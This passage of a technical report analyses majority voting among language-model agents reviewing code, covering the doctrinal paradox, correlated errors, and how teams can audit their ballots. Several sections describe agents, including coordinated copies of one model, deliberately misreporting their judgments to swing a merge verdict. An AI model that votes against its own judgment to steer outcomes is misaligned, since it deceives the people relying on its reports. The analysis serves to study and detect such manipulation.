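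For unconnected propositions, generalised single-peakedness amounts to separability, which means that the verdict an agent wants on one proposition doesn't depend on the verdicts on the others. This explains why the premise-based procedure is open to manipulation even though the agenda {p, q} has the median property. Agent 3 in the failing profile judges p false and q true, so its favourite verdict on the two premises is 01. Since 01 and 10 differ on both premises, every verdict lies between them, and single-peakedness requires Agent 3 to prefer 11 to 10. But if Agent 3 cares only about stopping the merge, it prefers 10, and it can change the verdict from 11 to 10 by falsely voting against q.

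### Joint misreporting

Even if a rule gives no single agent a reason to lie, several agents may still gain by lying together. This is a particular concern when a team contains copies of one model, because the copies may act together. Botan and colleagues give an example with five agents and three unconnected propositions. In this report's version, the propositions are that a change has tests, that it has clear names, and that it has documentation.

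| | Tests | Clear names | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone votes honestly, each of the first three agents disagrees with the verdict on two propositions. If these three all vote 111 instead, every proposition passes by three votes to two, and each of them disagrees with the verdict on only one. Each votes against its own judgment on one proposition and gains from the other two agents' false votes.

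Two agents can't both gain by misreporting together if they rank verdicts by Hamming distance. Where they agree on a proposition, honest votes already serve them both. Where they disagree, any change in the verdict helps one and hurts the other by the same amount. Botan and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for all closeness-respecting preferences. Suppose three agents vote only on p and q, and their honest judgments are 10, 01 and 00, so the honest verdict is 00. If the first agent cares mostly about p and the second mostly about q, both gain by voting 11. The verdict becomes 11, so each gets the result it wants on the proposition it cares about most and loses only on the other.

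With Hamming preferences and three or more unconnected propositions, members of a team of three cannot gain by misreporting together under majority voting. In larger teams, Botan and colleagues show that three members can sometimes manipulate any rule that applies the same quota to every proposition, unless the rule always accepts every proposition or always rejects every proposition. They expect strong logical connections between propositions to reduce the opportunities for manipulation.

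Copies of a model that reach the same judgments gain nothing by coordinating false votes, because any verdict they change by misreporting moves away from their shared judgment. Copies that judge differently, for example because each has read a different part of the code, can gain by coordinating false votes.

Botan and colleagues find that the temptation to break such deals gives some protection against them. If Agent 1 in the table returns to its honest ballot while Agents 2 and 3 keep voting 111, the verdict is 011, which is what Agent 1 believes. Agents 2 and 3 have the same temptation. If Agents 1 and 2 both withdraw, the verdict is 001, the worst possible result for Agent 3, so Agent 3 may refuse to join. Botan and colleagues prove that, under majority voting, every agent whose false ballot is needed for a joint manipulation would gain by withdrawing alone. Copies of one model may be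 less tempted, because a copy that expects the others to reason as it does can't count on being the only one to withdraw.

Botan and colleagues also suggest that narrow domain restrictions may offer full protection against manipulation. Restricting ballots to a single ordered list, such as 111, 100, 000 or the nested grades, achieves this for agents with closeness-respecting preferences. With an odd number of agents, the verdict is the middle ballot. A conspiracy can move it in one direction only if at least one member whose honest ballot is at the old verdict, or on the opposite side of it, votes beyond it in that direction. The old verdict lies between that agent's judgments and the new verdict, so the agent doesn't gain. This holds for conspiracies of any size, but only if the agents want verdicts that match their judgments. In a team of three, two agents that want every change merged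 can vote 111 each time.

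## Which kinds of similarity between agents produce aligned votes

A team made up of copies of one model, or of closely related models, will not necessarily cast aligned votes. Whether it does depends on what the agents have in common, as the four simple mathematical models below illustrate. The percentages follow arithmetically from each model's assumptions and are not estimates of how real agents behave.

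### Agents that differ only in strictness

Agents that see the same evidence and differ only in how much proof they demand are always aligned, as in the earlier example of strictness. Suppose the evidence supports p with strength s<sub>p</sub> and q with strength s<sub>q</sub>, and each agent accepts a premise when the strength of the evidence for it is at least the agent's standard t. The agent then accepts r when the weaker of the two strengths is at least t. So however strong the evidence is, for each of p, q and r, the agents with standards up to some level say yes and the rest say no.

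The agents may also demand more evidence for q than for p, as long as an agent that is stricter than another on one premise is never more lenient on the other. But differences in strictness guarantee alignment only if accepting more premises always moves the conclusion in the same direction. Suppose r is replaced by "send it back for one fix", which holds when the change meets exactly one of the two conditions. A lenient agent accepts both p and q, so it votes against sending the change back. A moderate agent accepts only p and votes to send it back, and a strict agent accepts neither and votes against. The majority then accepts p and rejects q but votes against sending the change back, which is inconsistent.

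Psychologists call this pattern of votes a Guttman scale, on which anyone who says yes to a demanding question also says yes to every easier one. With complete ballots, a profile is aligned exactly when negating some propositions turns it into a Guttman scale. In an aligned profile, each proposition's supporters stand at one end of the row. If we negate the propositions whose supporters stand at the right-hand end, all the groups of supporters start from the left, so the larger groups contain the smaller ones. The nesting test described earlier checks for the same structure.

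Real answers rarely fit a Guttman scale perfectly. Stochl, Jones and Croudace (2012), in *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses*, call its assumption of error-free data unrealistic. Item response theory, a branch of statistics used in many educational tests, replaces the fixed answers with probabilities. In the one-dimensional version, a single hidden quantity determines how likely each person is to say yes to each question. The Rasch model is a well-known example. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a form of it to language models, with a term for each rater's severity.

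For the code review, we can set the log-odds that an agent accepts a premise to k(s − t), where s is the strength of the evidence, t is the agent's standard, and k measures how closely the agent's answers follow the evidence. Suppose three agents have standards of −2, 0 and 2, and the evidence has strength 1 for p and −1 for q. Without noise, they vote 111, 100 and 000. The table shows how often noise produces the failing profile.

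| k | Chance of an unaligned profile |
|---|---|
| 0 (coin tosses) | 9.4% |
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.3% |
| No noise | 0 |

This calculation applies the model only to p and q. Item response theory assumes that an agent's answer to one question does not influence their answers to the others, but the answer on r depends entirely on the answers on p and q.

There is some evidence that language models differ in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although all the models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Correcting for strictness still left disagreements specific to each model, and rewording the English instructions changed the order of the models considerably. A new version of a model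 could be up to 133 points harsher or more lenient than the old one, so a team can't assume that its row will still hold after an update.

### Copies that slip independently

Suppose the agents are copies of one model with the same standards, but each copy misjudges each premise with probability e, independently of the other premise and the other copies. If p and q are both true, an agent votes 111 with probability (1 − e)², 100 and 010 with probability e(1 − e) each, and 000 with probability e².

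For three agents, the only unaligned profile is the failing one, which can occur in six orders. The chance of an unaligned profile, and so of an inconsistent verdict, is therefore

6e²(1 − e)⁴.

The probability of an inconsistent majority is 3.9% at an error rate of e = 0.1, 9.8% at e = 0.2, and at most 13.2%, at e = 1/3. The copies have the same training and the same error rate, but this does not make their mistakes fall into a single order.

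Contradictions are rarer when the change should not be merged. At e = 0.1, the chance of a contradiction is 0.4% if exactly one premise is true and 0.05% if neither is. If all four combinations of true and false premises are equally common, both premises are true 81% of the time when the team returns 110.

With five agents and e = 0.1, about 12.2% of profiles are unaligned, but only 3.3% give an inconsistent verdict. Most of the difference comes from one pattern, in which three agents vote 111, one votes 100 and one votes 010. This pattern occurs 8.6% of the time. The votes for 100 and 010 make the profile unaligned, but the three 111 votes are a majority on every proposition, so the verdict is 111, which is consistent.

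The gap widens as the team grows.

| Agents | Unaligned, e = 0.1 | Inconsistent, e = 0.1 | Unaligned, e = 0.2 | Inconsistent, e = 0.2 | Unaligned, e = 0.4 | Inconsistent, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 3.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% | 44.4% | 21.5% |
| 11 | 40.4% | 0.8% | 72.1% | 14.3% | 89.6% | 40.2% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.2% | over 99.9% | 96% |

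A larger team is more likely to contain all three of the ballots that together break alignment, but the verdict depends on how many agents cast each one. Let M(x) be the chance that a proposition wins a majority when each agent accepts it independently with probability x. The verdict is inconsistent when p and q win but r loses. Since p and q always win when r does, the chance of this is

M(1 − e)² − M((1 − e)²).

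Suppose both premises are true. If each agent is more likely than not to vote 111, the probability of a contradiction approaches 0 as the team grows. If each agent judges each premise better than a coin toss but votes 111 less than half the time, a contradiction becomes almost certain, because the majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. List (2002) proved this in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* and located the boundary at an accuracy of √0.5 on each premise, or an error rate of about 29%. With k true premises, accuracy must exceed the k-th root of 0.5, so ten premises require an error rate below 6.7%.

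In large groups, small differences near this boundary greatly change the chance of a contradiction. In List's calculations for 1,001 members, the chance is 74% if each member votes 111 with probability 0.49, and 100 and 010 with probability 0.2 each. If the probability of 111 rises to 0.51 and that of 000 falls by 0.02, the chance drops to 26%.

The formula's two terms also allow a comparison of two ways to decide on a merge. The first term is the chance that voting on p and q alone approves a good change, and the second is the chance that voting on r alone does. For three agents at e = 0.1, these are 94.5% and 90.5%. When only one premise is true, voting on the premises does slightly worse, approving the bad change 2.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a vote on r. Alabert and Farré (2018) use the same model of independent errors in *The doctrinal paradox* and find that, if wrong approvals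 and wrong rejections count equally, voting on the premises is the best of the three rules they compare for any odd team size and any accuracy above one half.

These results change if an agent's two judgments are not independent. List notes that contradictions disappear if each member is always right about both premises or wrong about both, since everyone then votes 111 or 000 when both are true. A partial link also makes contradictions less likely. If an agent's error rate on each premise is still 10%, but in half of its reviews its judgments on p and q are right or wrong together, perhaps because both depend on whether it managed to run the code, the chance of a contradiction among three agents falls from 3.9% to 1.0%. With the same error rate, the chance rises to 4.8% if no agent gets both premises wrong, perhaps because each one neglects at most one of the two checks.

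Specialisation can also make contradictions more likely. Suppose half the agents in a large team judge p correctly 95% of the time but only guess at q, while the other half do the reverse. Average accuracy on each premise is 72.5%, which is above List's boundary for identical agents. But each specialist votes 111 only 47.5% of the time, so the majority tends to accept p and q but reject r. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, extend List's analysis to agents with different, even correlated, underlying tendencies, as long as the remaining noise is independent. In a large team, the outcome depends mainly on the average of the agents' ballot probabilities, so the average accuracy on each premise can be misleading.

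### Copies that share their mistakes

Copies that read the same code with the same prompt may not err independently. Suppose that with probability c all the copies share one draw, errors included, and otherwise they err independently as before. When they share a draw, they cast the same ballot, so the verdict is consistent. For three agents and a change that deserves merging, the chance of a contradiction is therefore

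(1 − c) × 6e²(1 − e)⁴.

At e = 0.1, the possible results are as follows.

| c | Correct verdict, 111 | Inconsistent verdict, 110 | Consistent but wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 2.0% | 12.3% |
| 0.9 | 82.0% | 0.4% | 17.7% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 0 | 19.0% |

Each agent is as accurate in the last row as in the first. But as the copies share more of their mistakes, the team benefits less from having several reviewers, until it performs no better than one agent. The worst of these teams is also the one that contradicts itself least often, so judging them by consistency would favor that team.

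The copies' votes are aligned whenever they all agree about p, rightly or wrongly, even if they err independently on q. When they all accept p, the only possible ballots are 111 and 100, and when they all reject it, 010 and 000. If every copy misread a misleading specification in the same way, the team would be wrong about p but would not contradict itself.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, make a related criticism of the classical theory of juries, in which a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. That result requires jurors' votes to be independent of one another, given the truth. In courtrooms and many expert panels, jurors instead respond to the same evidence. The strictness model has the same limitation, because if the evidence for security is misleading, agents whose votes are perfectly aligned can still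 approve an insecure change.

Alignment, agreement and accuracy are therefore separate properties. Agents agree when they give the same answers, and they are accurate when their answers are true. They are aligned when they can be ordered in a single row so that, on each proposition, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes are on the other. If 99 of 101 agents vote 111 on a good change, one votes 100 and one votes 010, the team is nearly unanimous and almost all its members are right, but it isn't aligned. If all 101 vote 000 on the same change, they are aligned and unanimous but wrong.

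### Two model families

Suppose instead that the team draws its agents from two model families, and every agent in a family casts the same ballot. As shown earlier, a team with at most two distinct ballots is always aligned and adopts the larger group's ballot, so the smaller family never affects the verdict. With e = 0.1 for each family, the team gets at least one premise wrong on 19% of good changes, the same rate as a single agent, and adding more agents to either family doesn't lower it.

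A team of three families, each voting unanimously, behaves like three voters, unless one family has a majority and decides everything. For nine agents in three equal families that err independently of each other at e = 0.1, the chance of a contradiction is again 3.9%, compared with 1.4% for nine copies that all err independently.

### What to look for in the logs

A team's average agreement rate doesn't determine whether its votes are aligned. In the failing profile of 111, 100 and 010, each pair of agents agrees on one proposition out of three, so the average is one third. The profile 111, 111, 000 has the same average, because one pair agrees on all three propositions and the other two pairs agree on none, but it is aligned. A more informative measure is how often each agent in a pair accepted a given premise that the other rejected.

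If the agents differ in strictness, their disagreements go mostly one way. Suppose Agent A judged 80 of 100 changes secure and Agent B judged 60 secure. If their answers were unrelated, B would accept about 12 of the changes that A rejected. If B accepted only two of them, B looks like a stricter version of A. The agents should also fall in the same order on p, since an agent that is stricter on one premise and more lenient on the other has a different place in each ordering.

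Psychologists summarise such counts with a scalability coefficient, which here is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. Stochl and colleagues report that values above 0.5 conventionally indicate a strong scale. A high coefficient can mislead when some changes are secure and others aren't, because agents that are usually right give similar answers for that reason alone. Two equally strict copies that each err independently 10% of the time on an even mix of secure and insecure changes score 0.64. Their disagreements are split evenly between the two directions, so the direction of disagreements is a better clue than the coefficient to whether agents differ in strictness.

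Disagreements in both directions suggest random errors, especially if an agent changes its answers when it reviews the same code again. Repeating the review can reduce these errors. If each of three agents judges each premise three times independently and reports its more frequent answer, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, and the chance of a contradiction on a good change falls from 3.9% to 0.4%. But repetition doesn't remove an error that an agent makes every time. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores from one model made them more stable but not more accurate.

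Blocs are easy to spot, because agents from the same family return identical ballots vote after vote, including on changes that divide the families.

Shared mistakes leave no such trace, because a unanimous wrong ballot looks the same as a unanimous right one. To find them, the team has to review changes whose correct answer is already known, such as code with a planted security hole. If three agents each miss such holes 10% of the time and err independently, all three will miss the same hole about once in 1,000 reviews. If a single random draw decides the result for all three in half of the reviews, and they err independently in the rest, they will all miss it about once in 20.

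## What measurements of language-model teams show

No published study seems to have tested whether language-model agents' votes on connected propositions are aligned or value-restricted, how often their majority verdicts are inconsistent, or whether their rankings are single-peaked. One reason may be that few teams of agents vote on connected questions. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) surveyed 52 agent frameworks and found that most either let one agent decide or take a plurality vote, in which the answer with the most votes wins.

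*Beyond Arrow* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It looked for Condorcet cycles in results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, by treating six measures of performance, such as accuracy and running time, as voters that rank language models. In 51 of the subjects, at least one trio of measures produced a cycle among three models. Cycles could still be uncommon, because the search covered every trio of measures and counted a subject if it found a single cycle. Three voters who rank three options at random produce a cycle only once in 18 tries on average, but a search through enough trios will almost certainly find one.

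The other evidence is indirect and concerns how similar models are. Each finding fits some of the four patterns of similarity described earlier better than others.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

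A shared developer or base model makes this agreement more common. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer raised it by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6, other things being equal. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By the regression's estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors 13.5 points more often than two average models. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

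Choosing models from different companies is a weak safeguard against shared errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

These results support the pattern in which agents share their mistakes. But the measure doesn't work for the code review, because two agents that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree. The relevant measure for such questions is how often agents are wrong at the same time.

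Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets about how sentences relate to one another. A hundred people had already answered every question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it departed from their most common answer. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, the number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is roughly

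k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. On a dataset with only two possible answers, φ was 0.328, and the best model was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the panel.

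Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli drew a third of the questions from those people disagreed on most. However, human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

The correlation of errors on one proposition doesn't determine how often majority votes on connected propositions contradict each other. Suppose three agents review a change that deserves merging, and each misjudges each of two premises, p and q, 10% of the time. As in the earlier model of shared draws, their errors on each premise have a correlation of 0.391. If each agent is always either right about both premises or wrong about both, no contradiction can occur. If each agent is instead wrong about q exactly when a different agent is wrong about p (Agent 2 when Agent 1 is, Agent 3 when Agent 2 is, and Agent 1 when Agent 3 is), the chance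 of a contradiction is 14.8%. By Kohli's formula, the team is equivalent to 1.7 independent votes in both cases.

A more refined measure of similarity comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, is

(c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>),

where c<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models agree and c<sub>exp</sub> is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and can take account of how confident each model is. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. For example, two code reviewers that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their score is 0.5.

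CAPA ignores the direction of disagreements, which is the main clue to whether agents differ in strictness. Suppose two reviewers judge 50 secure changes and 50 insecure ones, and each makes ten mistakes, never on the same change. If the first wrongly accepts ten insecure changes and the second wrongly rejects ten secure ones, the first accepts and the second rejects in all 20 disagreements, so the second looks stricter. If each wrongly accepts five changes and wrongly rejects five, each is the one who rejects in ten of the disagreements, so neither looks stricter. CAPA is −0.11 in both cases.

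### How repeated samples from one model differ

Copies of a language model can disagree because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on several benchmarks. For comparison, the last column of the table gives a calculated figure for how often at least three of the five copies would be right if each erred independently and had the single copy's average error rate on every question.

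| Task | One copy | Vote of five copies | Three or more right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| Medical exam questions | 78.7% | 79.4% | 93.1% |

In arithmetic, the copies' mistakes look independent. The vote scores even higher than the figure in the last column, probably because different slips lead to different wrong numbers, so the right answer can win with only two votes. On the medical questions, voting adds less than one point, which suggests that the copies mostly repeat one another's mistakes. The same model's mistakes can therefore look independent on one task and shared on another. A code-review team might find independent mistakes on p and shared mistakes on q.

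These results concern separate questions, but a contradiction in the code review requires one copy to get p wrong and another to get q wrong when reviewing the same change. To estimate how often that happens, a study would have to sample many attempts at one task and record where each goes wrong. None seems to have done this.

*Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) comes fairly close. It cut a model's solution to a mathematics problem at successive points, had the same model finish it from each point, and compared the final answers. In experiments with seven models, widely scattered answers were a sign that the model was likely to be wrong. But the method records only the final answers, which are like votes on r without the votes on p and q.

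*ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how the steps within individual solutions depended on each other. Of the mistaken steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% contributed to a final answer that was still correct. To estimate how often a team's agents will misjudge p or q, one therefore has to examine their ballots rather than count the mistakes in their reasoning.

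The best-known claim that language models are alike concerns free text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82.

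Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that responses to the same request naturally resemble one another. They found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but they conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind. Even if it did, it would support only a general tendency to share ideas, and two agents that write nearly identical comments about a change can still vote differently on whether it is secure.

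### Whether one factor explains the answers

Agents that differ only in strictness are aligned because one quantity explains all their differences. Several studies have looked for such a quantity in models' test results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a general factor, but that factor didn't explain some patterns. For example, models that did better on a common-sense test than their general level would predict tended to do worse on a test of common misconceptions.

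A benchmark score averages many answers, so the noise in individual answers mostly cancels out. A team's single vote on a proposition isn't averaged this way, so studies of individual questions are more relevant. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compared a statistical model that assumed one ability with a model that assumed two, one for science and technology subjects and one for the rest. The two-ability model predicted unseen answers better, even though the two abilities had a correlation of 0.965. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to 5,055 language models' answers to 858 questions. The study used three because that number gave stable and interpretable results, so it doesn't test whether one factor would have been enough.

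In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) suggest that one ability may dominate because all language models first learn to predict text from the internet. They look for faulty exam questions by checking whether results on each question rise and fall with results on the others. A team could check its ballot the same way. If the agents keep to one order on most propositions but not on "it is secure", that proposition may be badly worded.

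Even a perfect single factor wouldn't guarantee aligned votes, because these studies measure ability rather than strictness. Suppose a change does what was asked but has a security flaw, and the flaw is the harder of the two to judge.

| | p (true) | q (false) | r (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest agent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strongest agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single scale of ability explains every answer on p and q, because a stronger agent is never wrong where a weaker one is right. But the weakest agent's mistakes on p and q cancel out, so it correctly rejects r, while the middle agent gets r wrong. The three agents' votes form the failing profile, and the majority verdict is 110.

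### Same-model teams and mixed teams

Mixing models should reduce shared mistakes, but the reported benefits depend on how the team combines its answers. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a mixed team did much better than a same-model team when a judge picked the best answer, but had no advantage under majority voting. Kohli's panel of models from seven families did no better than its best member.

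*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) reports that a system combining several outputs from one strong model scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to instructions, while a system combining outputs from different models scored 59.1%. The comparison is weak evidence about voting because another model merged the outputs into one response. Weak members may also have lowered the mixed system's score, since the individual models' scores ranged from 25.4% to 53.1%.

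Giving copies of one model different roles is an easier way to make them differ. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions in roles such as doctor and psychologist. The copies' vote was right on 82.4% of the questions, compared with 79.4% for copies without roles. On school mathematics, with a different set of roles, the vote was right 93.7% of the time, slightly below the 94.0% without roles.

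None of these studies recorded whether the votes were aligned, and more accurate answers don't imply more aligned votes. In the earlier model of shared draws, agents that shared fewer mistakes reached the correct verdict more often but also contradicted themselves more often. The same could happen to a team that mixes models to gain accuracy.

### Whether discussion makes votes more orderly

List argued that discussion can lead people to a meta-agreement, in which they differ along only one dimension. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens give their opinions before and after discussing an issue. For each group, they found the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common order, much like the largest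 aligned sub-team described earlier. This share tended to rise after discussion, especially on less prominent issues, although people did not generally agree more about which option was best.

Ottonelli and Porello (2013), in *On the Elusive Notion of Meta-Agreement*, argue that meta-agreement is very demanding once fully spelled out, and that it leaves little room for pluralism. People must settle on one dimension, place the options along it in the same order, and then rank the options by their distance from a favourite. Reviewers who consider both correctness and security have no obvious reason to settle on one dimension.

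In the simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) found that discussion usually brought rankings closer to a single-plateaued pattern. But when participants strongly favoured their own opinions, discussion tended to create majority cycles, whether or not they had reached a meta-agreement.

No comparable test with language-model agents seems to exist. The closest is *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), which covers 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. It uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how far participants agree about the considerations behind an issue with how far they agree about what to do. The agents matched human groups on discussion quality, but their scores on the index rose only slightly, mainly on the more tractable topics. A rise would suggest that the agents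 had come to understand the issue more similarly, but it wouldn't show that their votes fit a single order.

Other studies suggest that discussion brings agents closer to agreement without making them better informed. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave each agent some of the facts about an issue and tracked which facts survived the discussion. The agents' positions moved toward consensus, while up to 72% of the crucial facts disappeared.

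Choi and colleagues explain why discussion may not improve accuracy. In their mathematical model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds its peers' answers to the tallies. If the agents start with the same beliefs and all see one another's answers, the expected weight on the correct answer never changes. In their experiments, the agents' average accuracy changed little between rounds. On arithmetic, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B were right 99.0% of the time when they voted without discussion, but only 76.0% after two rounds in which each saw all the others' answers.

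Consensus makes a team aligned, because any profile with at most two distinct ballots is aligned. But this is ordinary agreement rather than meta-agreement. To test whether agents have come to share a dimension, one would have to check whether more of the profiles that still contain three or more distinct ballots after discussion are aligned than before.

Discussion can also disturb an existing order among a team's members. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) gave agents three different roles in a healthcare planning task and measured in 12 ways how clearly their scores reflected those roles. All 12 measures were clearly positive before the agents exchanged views. After they exchanged numerical scores, three were still clearly positive and six were clearly negative. After they exchanged arguments, one was clearly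 positive and three were clearly negative. Disagreement fell substantially in one condition, but in another it barely changed after the agents argued. If discussion can reverse the order of a team's members, an order identified from their first ballots may not fit their final ones.

In the code review, a single change of mind can produce the failing profile. If the agents first vote 111, 100 and 000, and a good argument then persuades the third agent that the code is secure, that agent's ballot changes to 010. This creates the failing profile even though the new ballot may well be closer to the truth.

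### How a team can measure its own votes

No published figures are enough to answer the question, so a team has to collect its own. It should record each agent's answers to p, q and r before counting the votes. If the agents discuss the change, it should record their answers both before and after the discussion. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) also recommends recording how often the advisers split and how their votes were distributed before being combined. For every ballot, the team should also log the model and version, prompt, role and sampling settings.

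The team should keep ballots exactly as the agents returned them. An agent may itself give an inconsistent answer, such as 110. This would violate the assumption that every member is consistent, and could produce a contradiction even on an agenda with the median property. If software quietly corrects such answers, the log will make the agents look more consistent than they are. It is better to report how often inconsistent answers occur and analyse the remaining reviews separately.

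For each set of complete and consistent ballots, the team can then check whether the profile is aligned, whether it is value-restricted and whether its majority verdict is consistent. The basic result is the share of reviews that pass each check. On the code-review agenda, the shares for alignment and value restriction are always equal, and in a team of three all three shares are equal. In a team of five or more, the results can also show how often the verdict was consistent only because of how many members cast each ballot. On larger agendas, the shares for alignment and value restriction can differ.

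These shares mean little without a comparison, because agents that make few mistakes will usually be consistent however those mistakes arise. Kohli's method provides a starting point. He grouped questions by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors independently within each group. This preserved each model's error rate but removed any tendency of the models to be wrong on the same questions.

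For a team of code reviewers, someone must first establish the right answers for a sample of changes, then group those changes by which premises are true and, if possible, by difficulty. The analysis then needs two shuffles within each group. The first rearranges each agent's answers on p and q separately and recalculates r, which shows how often contradictions would occur if all mistakes were unrelated. The second rearranges each agent's whole ballots, which preserves any link between that agent's answers on p and q but removes the links between agents.

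Suppose three agents each misjudge each premise of a good change 10% of the time. In half of its reviews, an agent is either right about both premises or wrong about both. In half of all reviews, the three agents share a single random draw, so they make the same judgments. With enough data, the results would be as follows.

| | Contradictions on good changes |
|---|---|
| First shuffle: separate answers | 3.9% |
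| Second shuffle: whole ballots | 1.0% |
| Actual votes | 0.5% |

The drop from 3.9% to 1.0% comes from the kinds of ballot that individual agents cast. Agents that differ only in strictness would also produce this drop, because they would rarely or never vote 010 when the evidence for security is the weaker of the two. The drop from 1.0% to 0.5% comes from links between the agents, which in this example are shared mistakes. The team shouldn't count the second drop as a success without also checking accuracy. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) treats accuracy, dependence and logical coherence as separate criteria, and the team should report them separately.

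If the agents seem to differ in strictness, the team can test this by using half of the reviews to order the agents from most to least strict and checking whether that order holds in the other half.

A team needs hundreds of reviews to measure its rate of contradictions. If it sees none in 300 independent reviews, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2.0% from an independent baseline of 3.9%, it needs roughly 700 reviews of good changes. It needs more if many of the changes come from the same project, since the agents may repeat the same mistake across similar code. The team also has to repeat the measurement when it changes a model or a prompt.

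## What one deviating member can change

When a team replaces one of its agents with a different model, the new agent's votes may not fit the pattern of the others. It may make mistakes, read the code differently or vote to get a particular result. If the other members are aligned, how much the new agent can change the majority result depends on the two middle members of their row.

### Reducing the vote to three ballots

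Suppose a team has an even number of aligned members, each with a complete and consistent judgment set. If a newcomer with any complete and consistent judgment set joins, the team's verdict on each proposition is the majority judgment of just the two middle members and the newcomer. We derive this result from List's argument about the middle members.

To see why, suppose there are 2m aligned members, so the enlarged team has 2m + 1 and a majority is m + 1. As shown earlier, a proposition that both middle members accept has at least m + 1 votes from the aligned members, so it wins however the newcomer votes. By the same reasoning, it loses if both middle members reject it. If they disagree, the aligned members split m to m and the newcomer decides.

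A newcomer changes nothing if the middle two members have identical judgment sets. If the two differ on a single proposition, the newcomer decides it, and the majority verdict is consistent because it matches the judgment set of one of them. If they differ on several propositions, the newcomer may side with one of them on some and with the other on the rest. The resulting mixture can be inconsistent unless the agenda has the median property.

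For the code review, these are all the possible verdicts when the middle two differ.

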